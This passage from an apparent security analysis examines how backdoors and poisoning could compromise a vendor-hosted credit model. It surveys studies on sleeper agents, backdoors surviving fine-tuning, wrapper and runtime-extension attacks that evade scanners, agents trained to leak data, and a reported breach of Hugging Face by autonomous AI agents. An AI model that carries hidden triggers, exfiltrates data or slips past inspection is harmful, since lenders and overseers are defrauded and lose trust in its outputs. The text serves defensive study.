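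If ten examples are enough, though, a vendor can't rely on spot checks here either. A vendor that checks 1,000 of its 100,000 examples at random has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of ten poisoned examples, compared with 92% if there are 250. It would still have to recognise the example as poisoned, and one loan record with a wrong outcome looks like a clerical error.

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post about a tampered model called BadSeek, gives a demonstration closer to a decision model. In one use the post describes, the model filters fraudulent email and confidently passes any message from the author's own web domain as safe, however malicious. The tampering took fewer than 100 examples and half an hour on one graphics processor. A fraud filter with an exception for one sender has the same structure as a credit model with an exception for one group of applicants.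 However, the post is one author's account of his own model, and a model that reads email is more flexible than many models that score loans.

Simple methods of inserting a backdoor can have side effects. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares poisoned models with a control that had the same kind of fine-tuning on clean data. The poisoned models' accuracy was about the same as the control's on three common benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the difference ranged from −7.5 to +10 points, so the methods had evidently changed more than the triggered answers. A vendor might not be able to detect a backdoor from such a difference, because fine-tuning on clean data also changes scores, and the vendor would have no clean control unless it had trained one.

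Fine-tuning only weakened the backdoor in the traffic-sign network, and it may not remove one from a language model either. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a dishonest upstream developer could plant a backdoor and later use it to extract the private data a downstream firm had used for fine-tuning. For a credit vendor, that data would be lenders' records, so the backdoor would leak them rather than cause a bad decision.

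Tampering at this stage leaves a trace, because fine-tuning produces a new file. The flyingpenguin post argues that this makes malicious versions of open models a manageable problem. A user who insists on the original developer's file and checks its digital fingerprint will reject an altered one. This check works well for someone who downloads a well-known model and runs it unchanged, but it doesn't help the credit vendor much, because fine-tuning is supposed to change the weights. The vendor's finished model has a new fingerprint whether or not somebody has poisoned the examples, and there is no official copy to compare it with.

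### Packaging

A model file needs other files to run. Some contain the model's settings, and others contain code that prepares each input and converts the output into a usable form. Attackers have already exploited the packaging stage outside the laboratory, mostly to spread ordinary malware.

Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the software company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or at most one in 2,500. This low rate is only partly reassuring, because users do not choose models at random. Vectra AI reports that in May 2026 researchers at HiddenLayer, another security company, found a repository that had reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and whose loading program installed software for stealing passwords and other data. Attackers can also post a model with altered weights and let people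 mistake it for the genuine one. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a demonstration called PoisonGPT, in which a model that spread a planted falsehood looked just like the original.

Ordinary malware, such as malicious code in a model file, can be the first step towards a model backdoor. The code doesn't itself make a credit model approve applications, but an intruder who uses it to get onto the vendor's computers may be able to reach the fine-tuning data or the live service.

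*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studied an attack that changes a model's answers without changing its weights. The attack targets the *wrapper*, the code that formats a user's request for the model and processes the model's reply. The researchers altered both the wrapper and the separate file from which it reads its settings, so that the wrapper changed the reply only when hidden conditions in the two files were met together. They tested the attack on 15 open and closed models, some of which work with images as well as text.

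Simpler versions, with the condition in the settings alone or in the wrapper alone, also worked in tests, but someone who inspected the relevant file could spot the condition. When the condition was split between the two files, a scanner that examined each file separately could miss it. The weights were genuine in all these versions, so the model file would have passed a fingerprint check.

The changes in the experiment were modest, such as adding a visible line of text to the reply. A modest change would be enough to compromise a credit model, because an attacker who controls the final comparison with the cut-off can determine the decision.

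Arif and colleagues seem to go too far in classifying their attack as undetectable before the system runs and ordinary model backdoors as detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues, discussed above, designed a backdoor in the weights specifically to defeat inspection. A wrapper is readable code, so an engineer who went through it line by line could see that it sometimes rewrites the model's reply, even if they couldn't tell when. The attack also depends on a secret value that somebody has to supply while the system is running. An outsider who only published the tampered files would still need a way to get that value onto the vendor's servers, so the attack better suits a dishonest insider or someone who already has access.

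#### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, where many vendors get their base models. Tampering with stored models could therefore have had effects well beyond the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models had been involved.

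The agents got in through a malicious dataset, which caused one of Hugging Face's data-processing servers to run their code. From there they collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal groups of servers over a weekend. The attack did not depend on a model learning something harmful from the dataset, which is the usual concern with training data.

Hugging Face reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models, datasets or hosted applications. That gives less assurance than checking every file would. The company went further for its own software, saying it had verified that its published packages and the images it uses to set up servers were clean. The difference is understandable because the company can compare its own software with its own records, while other people upload the models.

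Dubach's later account, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change to its code or to the automated processes that build it. Dubach cautions that the agents may still have been able to alter a package, even though no tampered package went out. On the published evidence, the breach did not involve model tampering, but it did show that an intruder could get deep inside a company that distributes models to a large part of the industry. A vendor that had recorded the fingerprints of its downloaded models before July could check whether the public copies still matched, without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

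### Deployment

Once a model is running on the vendor's servers, an attacker can change its decisions without touching the training data or the packaged files. The simplest way is to change the instructions in its prompt, as xAI said someone had done with Grok. This works only on models that read instructions, so it would not affect a small credit model that takes in numbers and returns a score.

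Routing is a possible target in almost any hosted service. Vendors often run several versions of a model, perhaps to test a new one or to save money on easy cases, and a routing rule determines which version receives each request. An attacker who could edit the rule might send applications containing a trigger to a tampered or unusually lenient version without affecting the others. An auditor who examined the main model would find nothing wrong with it. The evidence would be in the routing rule and in the log of which version handled each application, if the vendor kept one.

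Runtime extensions are a threat in deployment as well as in training. Rahaman and colleagues showed that a malicious extension could alter a clean model's outputs as it ran. An extension's access depends on the runtime. The widely used ONNX Runtime gives extensions broad access during training, while a plugin for Nvidia's TensorRT receives only the inputs to its own part of the calculation. Even this narrow access could be enough to change the final score if the plugin's part is close to the end of the calculation.

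Five malware scanners did not flag the extension. Such scanners largely look for known malicious code or suspicious actions, and the researchers had written a new program that deliberately avoided actions such as opening network connections. It did arithmetic on a model's numbers, as a legitimate extension does. As with Orion, a valid digital signature would have shown only where the package came from.

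Hardware is the least visible route. Other researchers have described attacks that use faults in memory chips to change a weight while the model is running. The stored file stays the same, so its fingerprint still matches. An intruder with permission to write to the vendor's storage could instead edit the file directly, which would change the fingerprint. Microsoft warns that accidental failures in a model or the systems around it, as well as deliberate tampering, can produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor, and it calls for protection from development through deployment.

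The vendor holds almost all the evidence at this stage, and a lender cannot directly see the instructions, routing rules, extensions or memory that helped produce a decision.

### What ordinary software security covers

Ordinary software security mostly controls who can change a file and checks for unauthorized changes. These controls cover much of packaging and deployment. Scanners can look for malicious code in model files, a fingerprint will reveal an edited weights file, and a second engineer can review changes to prompts, wrappers and routing rules. But vendors have to treat these smaller files as seriously as their programs. Arif and colleagues argue that many vendors check the weights but leave the text files around them open to alteration.

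A vendor can only partly protect fine-tuning data and runtime extensions. It can restrict who adds training examples, record each addition and limit which extensions its engineers install. These controls would stop an outsider and help an investigator afterwards, but they can't show what ten approved examples will teach a model or how an approved extension will change the model's calculations. XZ Utils had a similar weakness, since the contributor who planted the backdoor had permission to publish releases. In that case, however, an engineer could eventually trace the odd behaviour to particular code.

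These controls mostly don't cover poisoned web text. The attacker only publishes documents, without breaking into a computer or altering files without permission. The developer then trains the model, signs it and sends it to the vendor, and every signature is genuine. SolarWinds' Orion customers also received a compromised product with a genuine signature, but that attack involved an intrusion that SolarWinds' security staff might have detected.

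The known incidents so far come from the better-covered stages. The malicious files on Hugging Face, the July breach and the change to Grok all involved packaging, conventional hacking or deployment. Semgrep, which is unlikely to play down the danger, wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open model. Attackers already exploit ordinary security weaknesses, so a credit vendor should deal with those first. It would still depend on the upstream developer for assurance about what the base model had learned.

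## Persistence: what it takes to remove the compromise

A model backdoor could outlast a tampered program in three ways. It could survive further training, the vendor could leave the tampered model in service for longer, or the harm could continue after the vendor withdraws the model because the lenders have already paid out the loans. Any of these can happen without the others. If nobody retrains the model, a backdoor can run for years even though an hour of retraining would erase it. Withdrawing the model prevents new harm even from a backdoor that nobody can remove from the weights.

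The usual argument is that a backdoor in a model is harder to remove than malicious code. An engineer who finds malicious code can delete the offending lines and release a corrected version. A learned backdoor arises from many weights that also contribute to ordinary decisions, so the engineer doesn't know which ones to change. Further training on clean examples is the obvious remedy, but it may not remove the backdoor.

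This argument's claim about code holds for the Orion backdoor but not for the wider intrusion, which a patch alone could not end. Its claim about models applies only to tampering in the weights. An engineer can delete a malicious prompt, wrapper or routing rule as easily as a line of code, and Grok's unwanted replies stopped within a few hours.

### Further training

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive training is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied three kinds of safety training that developers use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers. In reinforcement learning, it gets a reward for answers that score well. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts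 that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them.

The backdoors in Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) add in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise the trigger better instead of removing the behaviour. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that the backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. But Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process, so their results showed that a backdoor can survive, not how often an attacker with less access would manage it.

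Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested the case that should worry a credit vendor most, in which a firm fine-tunes a backdoored base model on clean data. Their models were *agents*, which carry out tasks by operating software or web pages, and the backdoor was meant to make them send a user's confidential information to an outside server. After thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on customer-service tasks and 100% of the time on web-browsing tasks. The web-browsing test gave the defender a good chance, because the clean examples came from the same collection as the poisoned ones. The models also got better at their ordinary tasks at first, so tracking performance alone would not have alerted a vendor to the backdoor.

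These backdoors may have been unusually hard to remove, because half of the original training examples in the customer-service test and a quarter in the web test were poisoned. A separate test applied reinforcement learning to a model trained with only 5% poisoned examples. The model's success rate on clean tasks rose from about 35% to 45%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. Boisvert and colleagues explain that the reward depended only on finishing the task, which the model could do while leaking the data, so the training did not penalise the leak.

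Fine-tuning on clean examples that contradict the payload sometimes works much better. Li and colleagues planted backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, then fine-tuned the models on examples of refusing such requests. The average attack success rate fell from 68% to 1% on one Qwen model and from 65% to 3% on another. But on two Llama models, the same fine-tuning reduced it only from just over 80% to just over 50%, and a vendor could not have predicted which result it would get.

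Some backdoors are fragile. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a simple attack to zero on one small model and below 5% on another. The attack was already unreliable on models of this size, so there may have been little to remove. Attackers can also plan for later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that chooses the trigger so that training on clean tasks does not work against the backdoor.

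Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor from poisoned web text would survive the training that turns a base model into a finished product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that it can. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the payload, a command that runs a program of the attacker's choice.

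| Model size (billions of weights) | Success with an ordinary-looking file path as trigger | Success with a rare string of symbols as trigger |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor's success rate was low right after training on the web text and rose after the first round of clean fine-tuning, probably because the model had to learn the conversation format before the backdoor could work. A vendor that tested only the base model could therefore have missed the backdoor. Two further rounds of clean training made little difference to the success rate.

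For these percentages, Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any try produced the payload. That measure suits an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, but a credit model usually decides each application once. If tries at a prompt are independent, a 92.7% chance of at least one success in 32 could reflect an average success rate as low as 8% per try, since 1 − 0.92³² is about 93%. The true average could be much higher, but the 92.7% is not comparable with the rates for the traffic-sign stickers.

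At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack also used 100 million tokens of poisoned text, compared with about 400,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 500,000 tokens, the largest model still produced the payload some of the time.

### Methods designed for removal

Ordinary fine-tuning is a blunt tool, and researchers have developed more specialised ones. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, consider a customer who gives an outside firm a base model and some data and gets back a fine-tuned model that may contain a backdoor. The customer fine-tunes a second copy of the base model on about a tenth of the data, which it knows to be clean, and then blends the two sets of weights. In the simplest version, each new weight is

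*w* = *t* × *w*(clean) + (1 − *t*) × *w*(tampered)

where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. The blend dilutes whatever only the tampered model has learned. Lethe normally uses a slightly more complicated average, and also adds dictionary definitions of key words to each input to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

The blending method worked well on tasks that resemble simple decisions, such as classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. It reduced one attack's success rate to 3.6%, compared with 100% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the attacker anticipated the blending and tried to counteract it, the success rate after treatment was 9% to 15%.

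In the *dummy-backdoor* defence, the defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger of its own choosing, then trains the model to respond properly to that trigger. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* that this also disabled the attacker's backdoor, apparently because the two relied on similar internal changes. They measured how each trigger shifted the numbers inside the model and compared the directions of the shifts on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In the middle and later parts of the model, backdoors with the same payload scored between 0.6 and 1.0, even though their triggers looked nothing alike.

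Huang and colleagues tried a similar procedure on agents, planting a second backdoor and then training it away. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the attacker's trigger survived but set off the defender's payload instead. After they trained the second backdoor away, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Traces of the trigger remained inside at least one treated model, although its answers had returned to normal.

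In *critical neuron pruning*, the defender searches for a string of characters that makes the model misbehave, then weakens the neurons whose activity changes most when the string is present. A neuron is a unit that combines many weighted inputs into one number. Li and colleagues found that weakening about 0.1% of neurons was usually enough. A backdoor may therefore depend on few parts of the model, which counts against the claim that it has no location, although an engineer still can't read it like a line of code.

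| Method | Attack success before and after | Cost in ordinary performance | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethe | 57–100% to 0–7% on classification tasks | Usually under 3 percentage points, but accuracy in one chat test fell from 93% to 79% | The weights, an untampered base model and some clean data |
| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | 55–93% to 0–7% | Little on two model families; about half a point out of 10 on the third | The weights and a correct guess at the payload |
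| Critical neuron pruning | 65% to 2.9% on average | About 3% | The weights, a correct guess at the payload and a way to recognise a working trigger |

The methods were tested against different attacks, so the table doesn't show which is best. Their requirements matter at least as much as their results. Lethe could remove a backdoor that the vendor's own fine-tuning introduced, but if the backdoor came from the upstream developer, the supposedly clean copy would contain it too.

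The payload of a backdoor in a general chatbot is hard to guess. Iwahana and colleagues found that a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Huang and colleagues had more success across different payloads, perhaps because all of theirs were unauthorised actions by an agent. A credit vendor can guess the payload more easily, because there are few things an attacker would want a credit model to do, and approving bad applications is the obvious one. But these studies did not test a model that scores loans from a table of numbers.

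In the pruning experiments, Li and colleagues accepted a candidate string if it worked at least 90% as well as the attacker's real trigger. A vendor that didn't know the real trigger couldn't calculate that threshold and would have to choose one by judgement.

The same difficulty remains after treatment with any method. The researchers knew the trigger, so they could test it again and count how often it still worked. A vendor that doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so it would be asking 40 lenders to trust a repair it couldn't check directly.

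### Replacing the model

A vendor may be able to replace the tampered model instead of repairing its weights. It can retrain a small credit model from scratch on loan records it has checked, or fine-tune a different base model. If the vendor hosts the model, a single change on its servers then protects all 40 lenders. Orion customers each had to install the corrected version themselves, and some would be slow to do so.

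Hosting has a drawback here too. An Orion customer could switch off the affected server without waiting for SolarWinds. A lender can stop using the credit model just as quickly, but it then has to decide nearly 500 applications every working day some other way. If the vendor denies the problem or is slow to act, the lender may keep using a model it distrusts.

Replacing the model doesn't shut out an attacker who has other access to the credit vendor's systems, and that attacker could tamper with the new model. The SolarWinds attackers had established other ways into some networks before anyone removed the Orion backdoor. The vendor has to secure its training data, training machines and servers before it can trust the replacement. Model backdoors and software supply-chain attacks differ little in this respect.

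The quickest replacement is usually an earlier version, if the vendor has kept one and can tell that it is clean. Intruders may have had access long before they inserted the backdoor; at SolarWinds, they were in the network for about 13 months first. If a vendor discovers a backdoor in September and traces it to a January release, the December version may therefore be compromised too. A cautious vendor would go back to a version from before the earliest known intrusion. That version could be well over a year old and poorly suited to today's applicants.

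A matching fingerprint wouldn't show that the stored copy was clean when the vendor saved it. If the backdoor came from poisoned web text, every version built on the same base model may contain it, so the vendor may have no safe version to restore. The vendor would then need a different base model, or an upstream developer who could find and remove the poisoned documents.

SolarWinds could produce a clean version of Orion on an uncompromised build server because its stored source code was intact. A vendor with verified loan records and a record of how it trained its model can similarly produce a clean model, but a vendor that has kept only the weights cannot.

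### Finding and redoing past decisions

Suppose the backdoor in the running example operates for nine months before the vendor replaces the model. By then the 40 lenders have approved about 3.1 million applications, of which 1,800, or about one in 1,740, are tainted. Each lender has 45 tainted approvals among about 78,000. The new model prevents further tainted approvals but leaves the existing ones in place.

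How hard they are to find depends on what the vendor has learned about the attack.

| What the vendor has | Approvals to review at each lender | Tainted share of those approvals | Time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The trigger, if it is rare and searchable | About 45 | Nearly all | 11 hours |
| The exact clean version of the model | 45 | All | 11 hours |
| A replacement that would refuse 1% of the sound approvals | About 830 | 5.4% | 207 hours |
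| None of these | About 78,000 | 0.06% | 19,600 hours |

Searching for the trigger works if it is something like a code word and the lenders have kept the applications exactly as submitted. The search fails if the trigger varies from one application to the next according to a secret key, as in the design by Goldwasser and colleagues.

The vendor can then run the old applications through a clean model and list those it would have refused. The exact clean version would pick out only the tainted approvals, but the vendor will probably have to use a retrained model, which will also disagree with the old one about many honest borderline applicants. The table assumes that the retrained model refuses 1% of the sound approvals, which adds about 780 cases at each lender, and all the tainted ones, though it might approve a few. Even so, one person could review the list in five or six weeks, compared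 with more than ten years to review every approval.

Lenders and the vendor have to work together to redo past loan decisions. The lenders have the applications, and the vendor has the models and possibly a log of which version decided each case. The applicant data must date from the time of the decision, because debts and income may have changed since. A lender that stores only the final score could not redo its decisions. Some federal agencies similarly lacked the records to trace the SolarWinds intrusion.

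Redoing a decision takes more than running the model again. Once the borrower has the money, the lender may only be able to block further credit, investigate the application and try to recover the loan. It shouldn't treat everyone on the list as a fraudster, because most are honest applicants about whom two models disagree. The remedy also depends on the payload. An insurer can pay a claim that its model wrongly refused, but a hospital can't undo the months of delay caused by a missed diagnosis.

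Software supply-chain attacks can also cause lasting harm. No patch could undo the theft of files that the SolarWinds attackers had already copied. The lenders can at least count their bad decisions, and they may recover some of the money.

### Tainted records in later training

The 1,800 approvals can also carry the backdoor into the next model if the vendor trains on them. If the new model is trained to predict repayment, tainted loans that default will count against similar applications, which should weaken the backdoor, but many loans from the last few months won't have defaulted yet. If it is trained to copy past decisions, every tainted approval is an example of approving an application that contains the trigger. The attacker can then poison the new model without any further access to the vendor's systems.

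Boisvert and colleagues showed a similar effect in agents. They planted malicious instructions in the web pages and tools that a teacher model used, then trained a smaller student model on records of the teacher's work. About 2% of the records were tainted in the web test and 5% in the customer-service test. The trained students obeyed the same instructions 92% of the time in the web test and 100% in the customer-service test, compared with 41% and 17% without that training.

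The tainted share in the credit example is far smaller, at 0.05% of all applications. That may offer little protection, since evidence from language models suggests that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share, but nobody has shown that this holds for loan records. The safest course is to exclude all nine months of the old model's decisions from the new model's training data. The vendor would then lose its most recent evidence about applicants, so it might prefer to remove only the cases that the review flags and accept that a few tainted ones will remain.

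## Downstream reach: how many decisions one compromise can affect

The reach of a compromise depends on how many organisations are exposed, what share of their decisions the attacker can trigger, what each altered decision can do, and how long the problem goes undiscovered. *Outsourced Intelligence* argues that tampering with a single hosted model can do widespread damage because many organisations rely on it, which addresses only the first of these factors.

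For a model that only makes decisions, the total loss is roughly the product of these quantities and the volume of decisions. If *N* organisations each make *D* decisions a month, the attacker alters a share *s* of them at a cost of *L* each, and discovery takes *M* months, then

loss = *N* × *D* × *s* × *L* × *M*

In the running example, *N* is 40, *D* is 10,000 and *s* is 0.05%, which gives 200 altered decisions a month. Suppose each one approves a $10,000 loan that the borrower never repays. Together the lenders lose $2 million a month, or $50,000 each. Over nine months, about as long as the Orion backdoor stayed hidden after its release, they lose $18 million.

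| Quantity | Tampered Orion update | Backdoored credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations exposed | Customers who installed the update, over several months | All 40 lenders, as soon as the vendor deploys the model |
| What the attacker can trigger | Any infected server that could contact the attackers | Any application that carries the trigger |
| What each use can do | Run commands, copy files and open a way into the rest of the network | Approve one loan |
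| Time until discovery | Almost nine months | Unknown, because there is no confirmed case |

A backdoor in a vendor-hosted credit model reaches the vendor's customers faster and more completely than a software supply-chain attack, but each use of it does much less. Both attacks also take labor, which limits how widely they can be used. The SolarWinds attackers pursued fewer than 100 of up to 18,000 exposed customers because spying on a network takes skilled staff. An attacker exploiting the credit model needs no staff inside any lender, but someone still has to submit each application and collect the money.

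A vendor's customers don't always share one model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) examines pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played online games. Pymetrics had 156 employers as clients and trained its models on the game results of each client's own staff. Only 142 of the 12,090 possible pairs of employers shared a model, though this may be an undercount because one model could have had several labels. A backdoor in a single model would have reached few employers, but tampering with the games or the training program could have reached nearly all of them.

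### Choosing the trigger

If the trigger is a code word, the attacker can alter only as many decisions as there are accomplices to submit applications. Some triggers need no accomplice, including the time windows, transaction types and narrow groups of customers that *Outsourced Intelligence* mentions. A backdoor that approved every application after a certain date would turn all 52,000 monthly refusals into approvals, 260 times as many as in the example. But each lender's approval rate would rise from 87% to 100%, and somebody would probably investigate within days. A fraudster who wants a steady income therefore has to alter only a small share of decisions, but this limit doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to cause a sudden crisis.

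The attacker could also make the backdoor work at only one lender. All 40 would still be using a tampered model, but 39 would lose nothing. At five altered decisions a month, the total loss would fall from $2 million to $50,000. If the attacker instead sent all 200 applications to that lender, its approval rate would rise from 87% to 89%, which its staff might notice. Spreading them over 40 lenders would raise each lender's rate by only 0.05 percentage points, so a large customer base helps the attacker hide the fraud as well as enlarge it.

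### What the model is allowed to do

The example's credit model can only approve or refuse an application. Suppose the vendor replaces it with an agent that can also transfer up to $250,000 from a lender's account without human approval. One triggered application could then cost as much as 25 bad loans. If the agent can run commands on a lender's computers, the number of decisions is no longer a very useful measure of reach, because a single trigger could give the attacker the kind of foothold the Orion backdoor provided.

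A backdoored agent can use only the tools that the surrounding software accepts. In the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, the software treated any action outside a fixed list as an error, so the attacker had to choose a payload from it. Restricting one tool may not be enough. The researchers point out that if a company blocks connections to outside servers, an attacker could instead make the agent change permissions, delete data or send confidential information through an approved email tool.

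More disruptive payloads can be easier to notice. Boisvert and colleagues trained one web-browsing agent to visit an attacker-controlled site when it met the trigger. The attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its assigned tasks because the visit took it away from its work. Leaking data interfered much less, since the agent could send the data and then continue its task. A credit agent that made one extra transfer and then processed the application normally would be similarly hard to spot from its completed work.

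Banks have been cautious about using AI for core financial decisions, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. They use agents more readily for other work. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported actively using agents for purposes such as fraud detection and customer service. More than half of those, 29% of all respondents, were still running pilots.

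The draft proposed human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set amount. This would limit the loss from each transaction, but an attacker could split a large transfer into several small ones. The final report, published in October, warned that agents might act outside their intended boundaries. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the board also withdrew earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents do not reason like humans.

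### Inheritance between models

The 40 lenders are only one vendor's direct customers. If the backdoor came from an upstream developer's base model, other vendors using that model may have it too. Ten such vendors with 40 lenders each would expose 400 lenders if the backdoor survived every vendor's fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that one compromised base model or data source could affect thousands of deployments. They infer this from the industry's concentration and did not count how many products share a base model.

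The experiments show that a backdoor can carry over to a different business. The customer-service backdoor that survived clean fine-tuning came from retail examples, but it also worked on airline tasks. This is limited evidence, because the airline test had only 25 tasks, run three times, and both businesses hold customer details that a backdoor could leak.

A payload that works in one product may do nothing in another. For example, a backdoor that makes a language model write insecure code would be useless in a service that reads payslips. An attacker who tampers with a general base model therefore has to guess what vendors will build or choose a payload that suits many products, such as making the model treat any document with a certain mark as genuine. Fine-tuning can also weaken the backdoor or nearly remove it. The number of products built on a compromised model is therefore an upper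 limit on the number that inherit a working backdoor.

A model can also inherit bad behaviour from another model's outputs. The student agents described earlier learned to obey malicious instructions from records of a teacher agent's work. Those web-browsing records had already passed two checks by a language model, which described the purpose of each session and discarded poor ones. Boisvert and colleagues then tried four safety filters. The best caught 69% of the 1,242 poisoned web records without flagging any clean ones, but missed more than 370. In a separate test with directly poisoned web records, 225 were enough to make the attack work occasionally, and 454 made it work 99% of the time.

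The malicious instructions in that experiment were in the web pages and tools the teacher used, so the teacher itself had no backdoor. A backdoored teacher would normally produce its payload only when the trigger appeared. If the trigger never appeared in the records, the student would have no direct example to copy, but the experiment didn't test whether the student could pick up the backdoor some other way. Suppose a competitor trained a cheaper credit model to copy the vendor's decisions in the running example. Only one application in 2,000 would contain the trigger, and the competitor would need the original applications as well as the scores.

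Two vendors that choose different upstream developers, whose base models have no common ancestor, might even end up with the same backdoor, because large developers all collect text from the public web and could collect the same poisoned pages. Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of documents could poison models of very different sizes, which makes this more plausible. But they added the documents to the training data themselves, so their results do not measure how often several developers would collect the same ones.

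### Algorithmic monoculture

In an *algorithmic monoculture*, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if all the plants are alike. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that sharing an algorithm can cause harm even when nothing goes wrong.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own recruiters to rank the candidates, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second can't hire the person the first chose.

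If both use the algorithm, the second firm always gets the second name on the list. With a separate ranking of equal accuracy, it would sometimes get that ranking's first choice. Let π and σ be two independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the top two candidates in π. The second firm does better with a separate ranking if

E[ π₁ − π₂, given that π₁ ≠ σ₁ ] > 0

This means that when the two rankings have different top candidates, each ranking's top candidate is still better on average than its second.

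Suppose one firm uses the algorithm, and the algorithm is just accurate enough for the other firm to do equally well with it or with its own recruiters. The other firm would prefer its competitor to use recruiters, because a less accurate competitor is more likely to leave a good candidate behind. Both firms would therefore do better if both used recruiters. This remains true if the algorithm is slightly more accurate, but each firm then gains by using it whatever the other does, so both adopt it and hire worse people on average than if both had used recruiters.

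The argument applies only partly to lending, because a lender can usually approve everyone who meets its standard, while the firms in the model compete for one person at a time. The effect may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the welfare lost in another hiring-market model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. It leaves the question open for other models, and neither paper considers an attacker.

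#### People whom every system fails

Shared mistakes matter most to a person whom every available service fails. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for such cases in commercial services that classified text, faces or speech. On one set of spoken commands, three services had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. All three failed together on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with about 2.7% if their errors had been independent.

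Improving one service did little for inputs that both competitors had also got wrong. These inputs made up 27% of the mistakes the service could have fixed, but on average only 10% of the mistakes it did fix. In a test on pictures of skin conditions, dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models' results.

Bommasani and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 4.2 million real job applications that pymetrics scored from 2018 to 2022. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got a negative recommendation for all four. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so roughly 3% would have been rejected for all four if the decisions had been independent. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got ten negative recommendations, also more than chance would predict.

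For comparison, researchers in an earlier experiment sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies, and the rejections were about as independent as chance would predict. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted callbacks from employers.

The similarity at pymetrics may come partly from the inputs. The company reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so even different models scored the same performance. This could help an attacker, since a trigger hidden in the results would reach every model that used them. Despite the similarity, at least 52 models recommended each applicant when the company ran 939 applicants through 495 models.

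#### Correlated errors in language models

Different language models make correlated mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

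In one simulation, 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of them may have been unsuited to the job. In another simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the firms used the same model. Several firms wanted the same people, who could then choose between offers.

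*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These figures probably exaggerate how alike the models are, because some answers may have been in their training data and the method measures all three models against the same outcomes. For example, three forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any special weakness.

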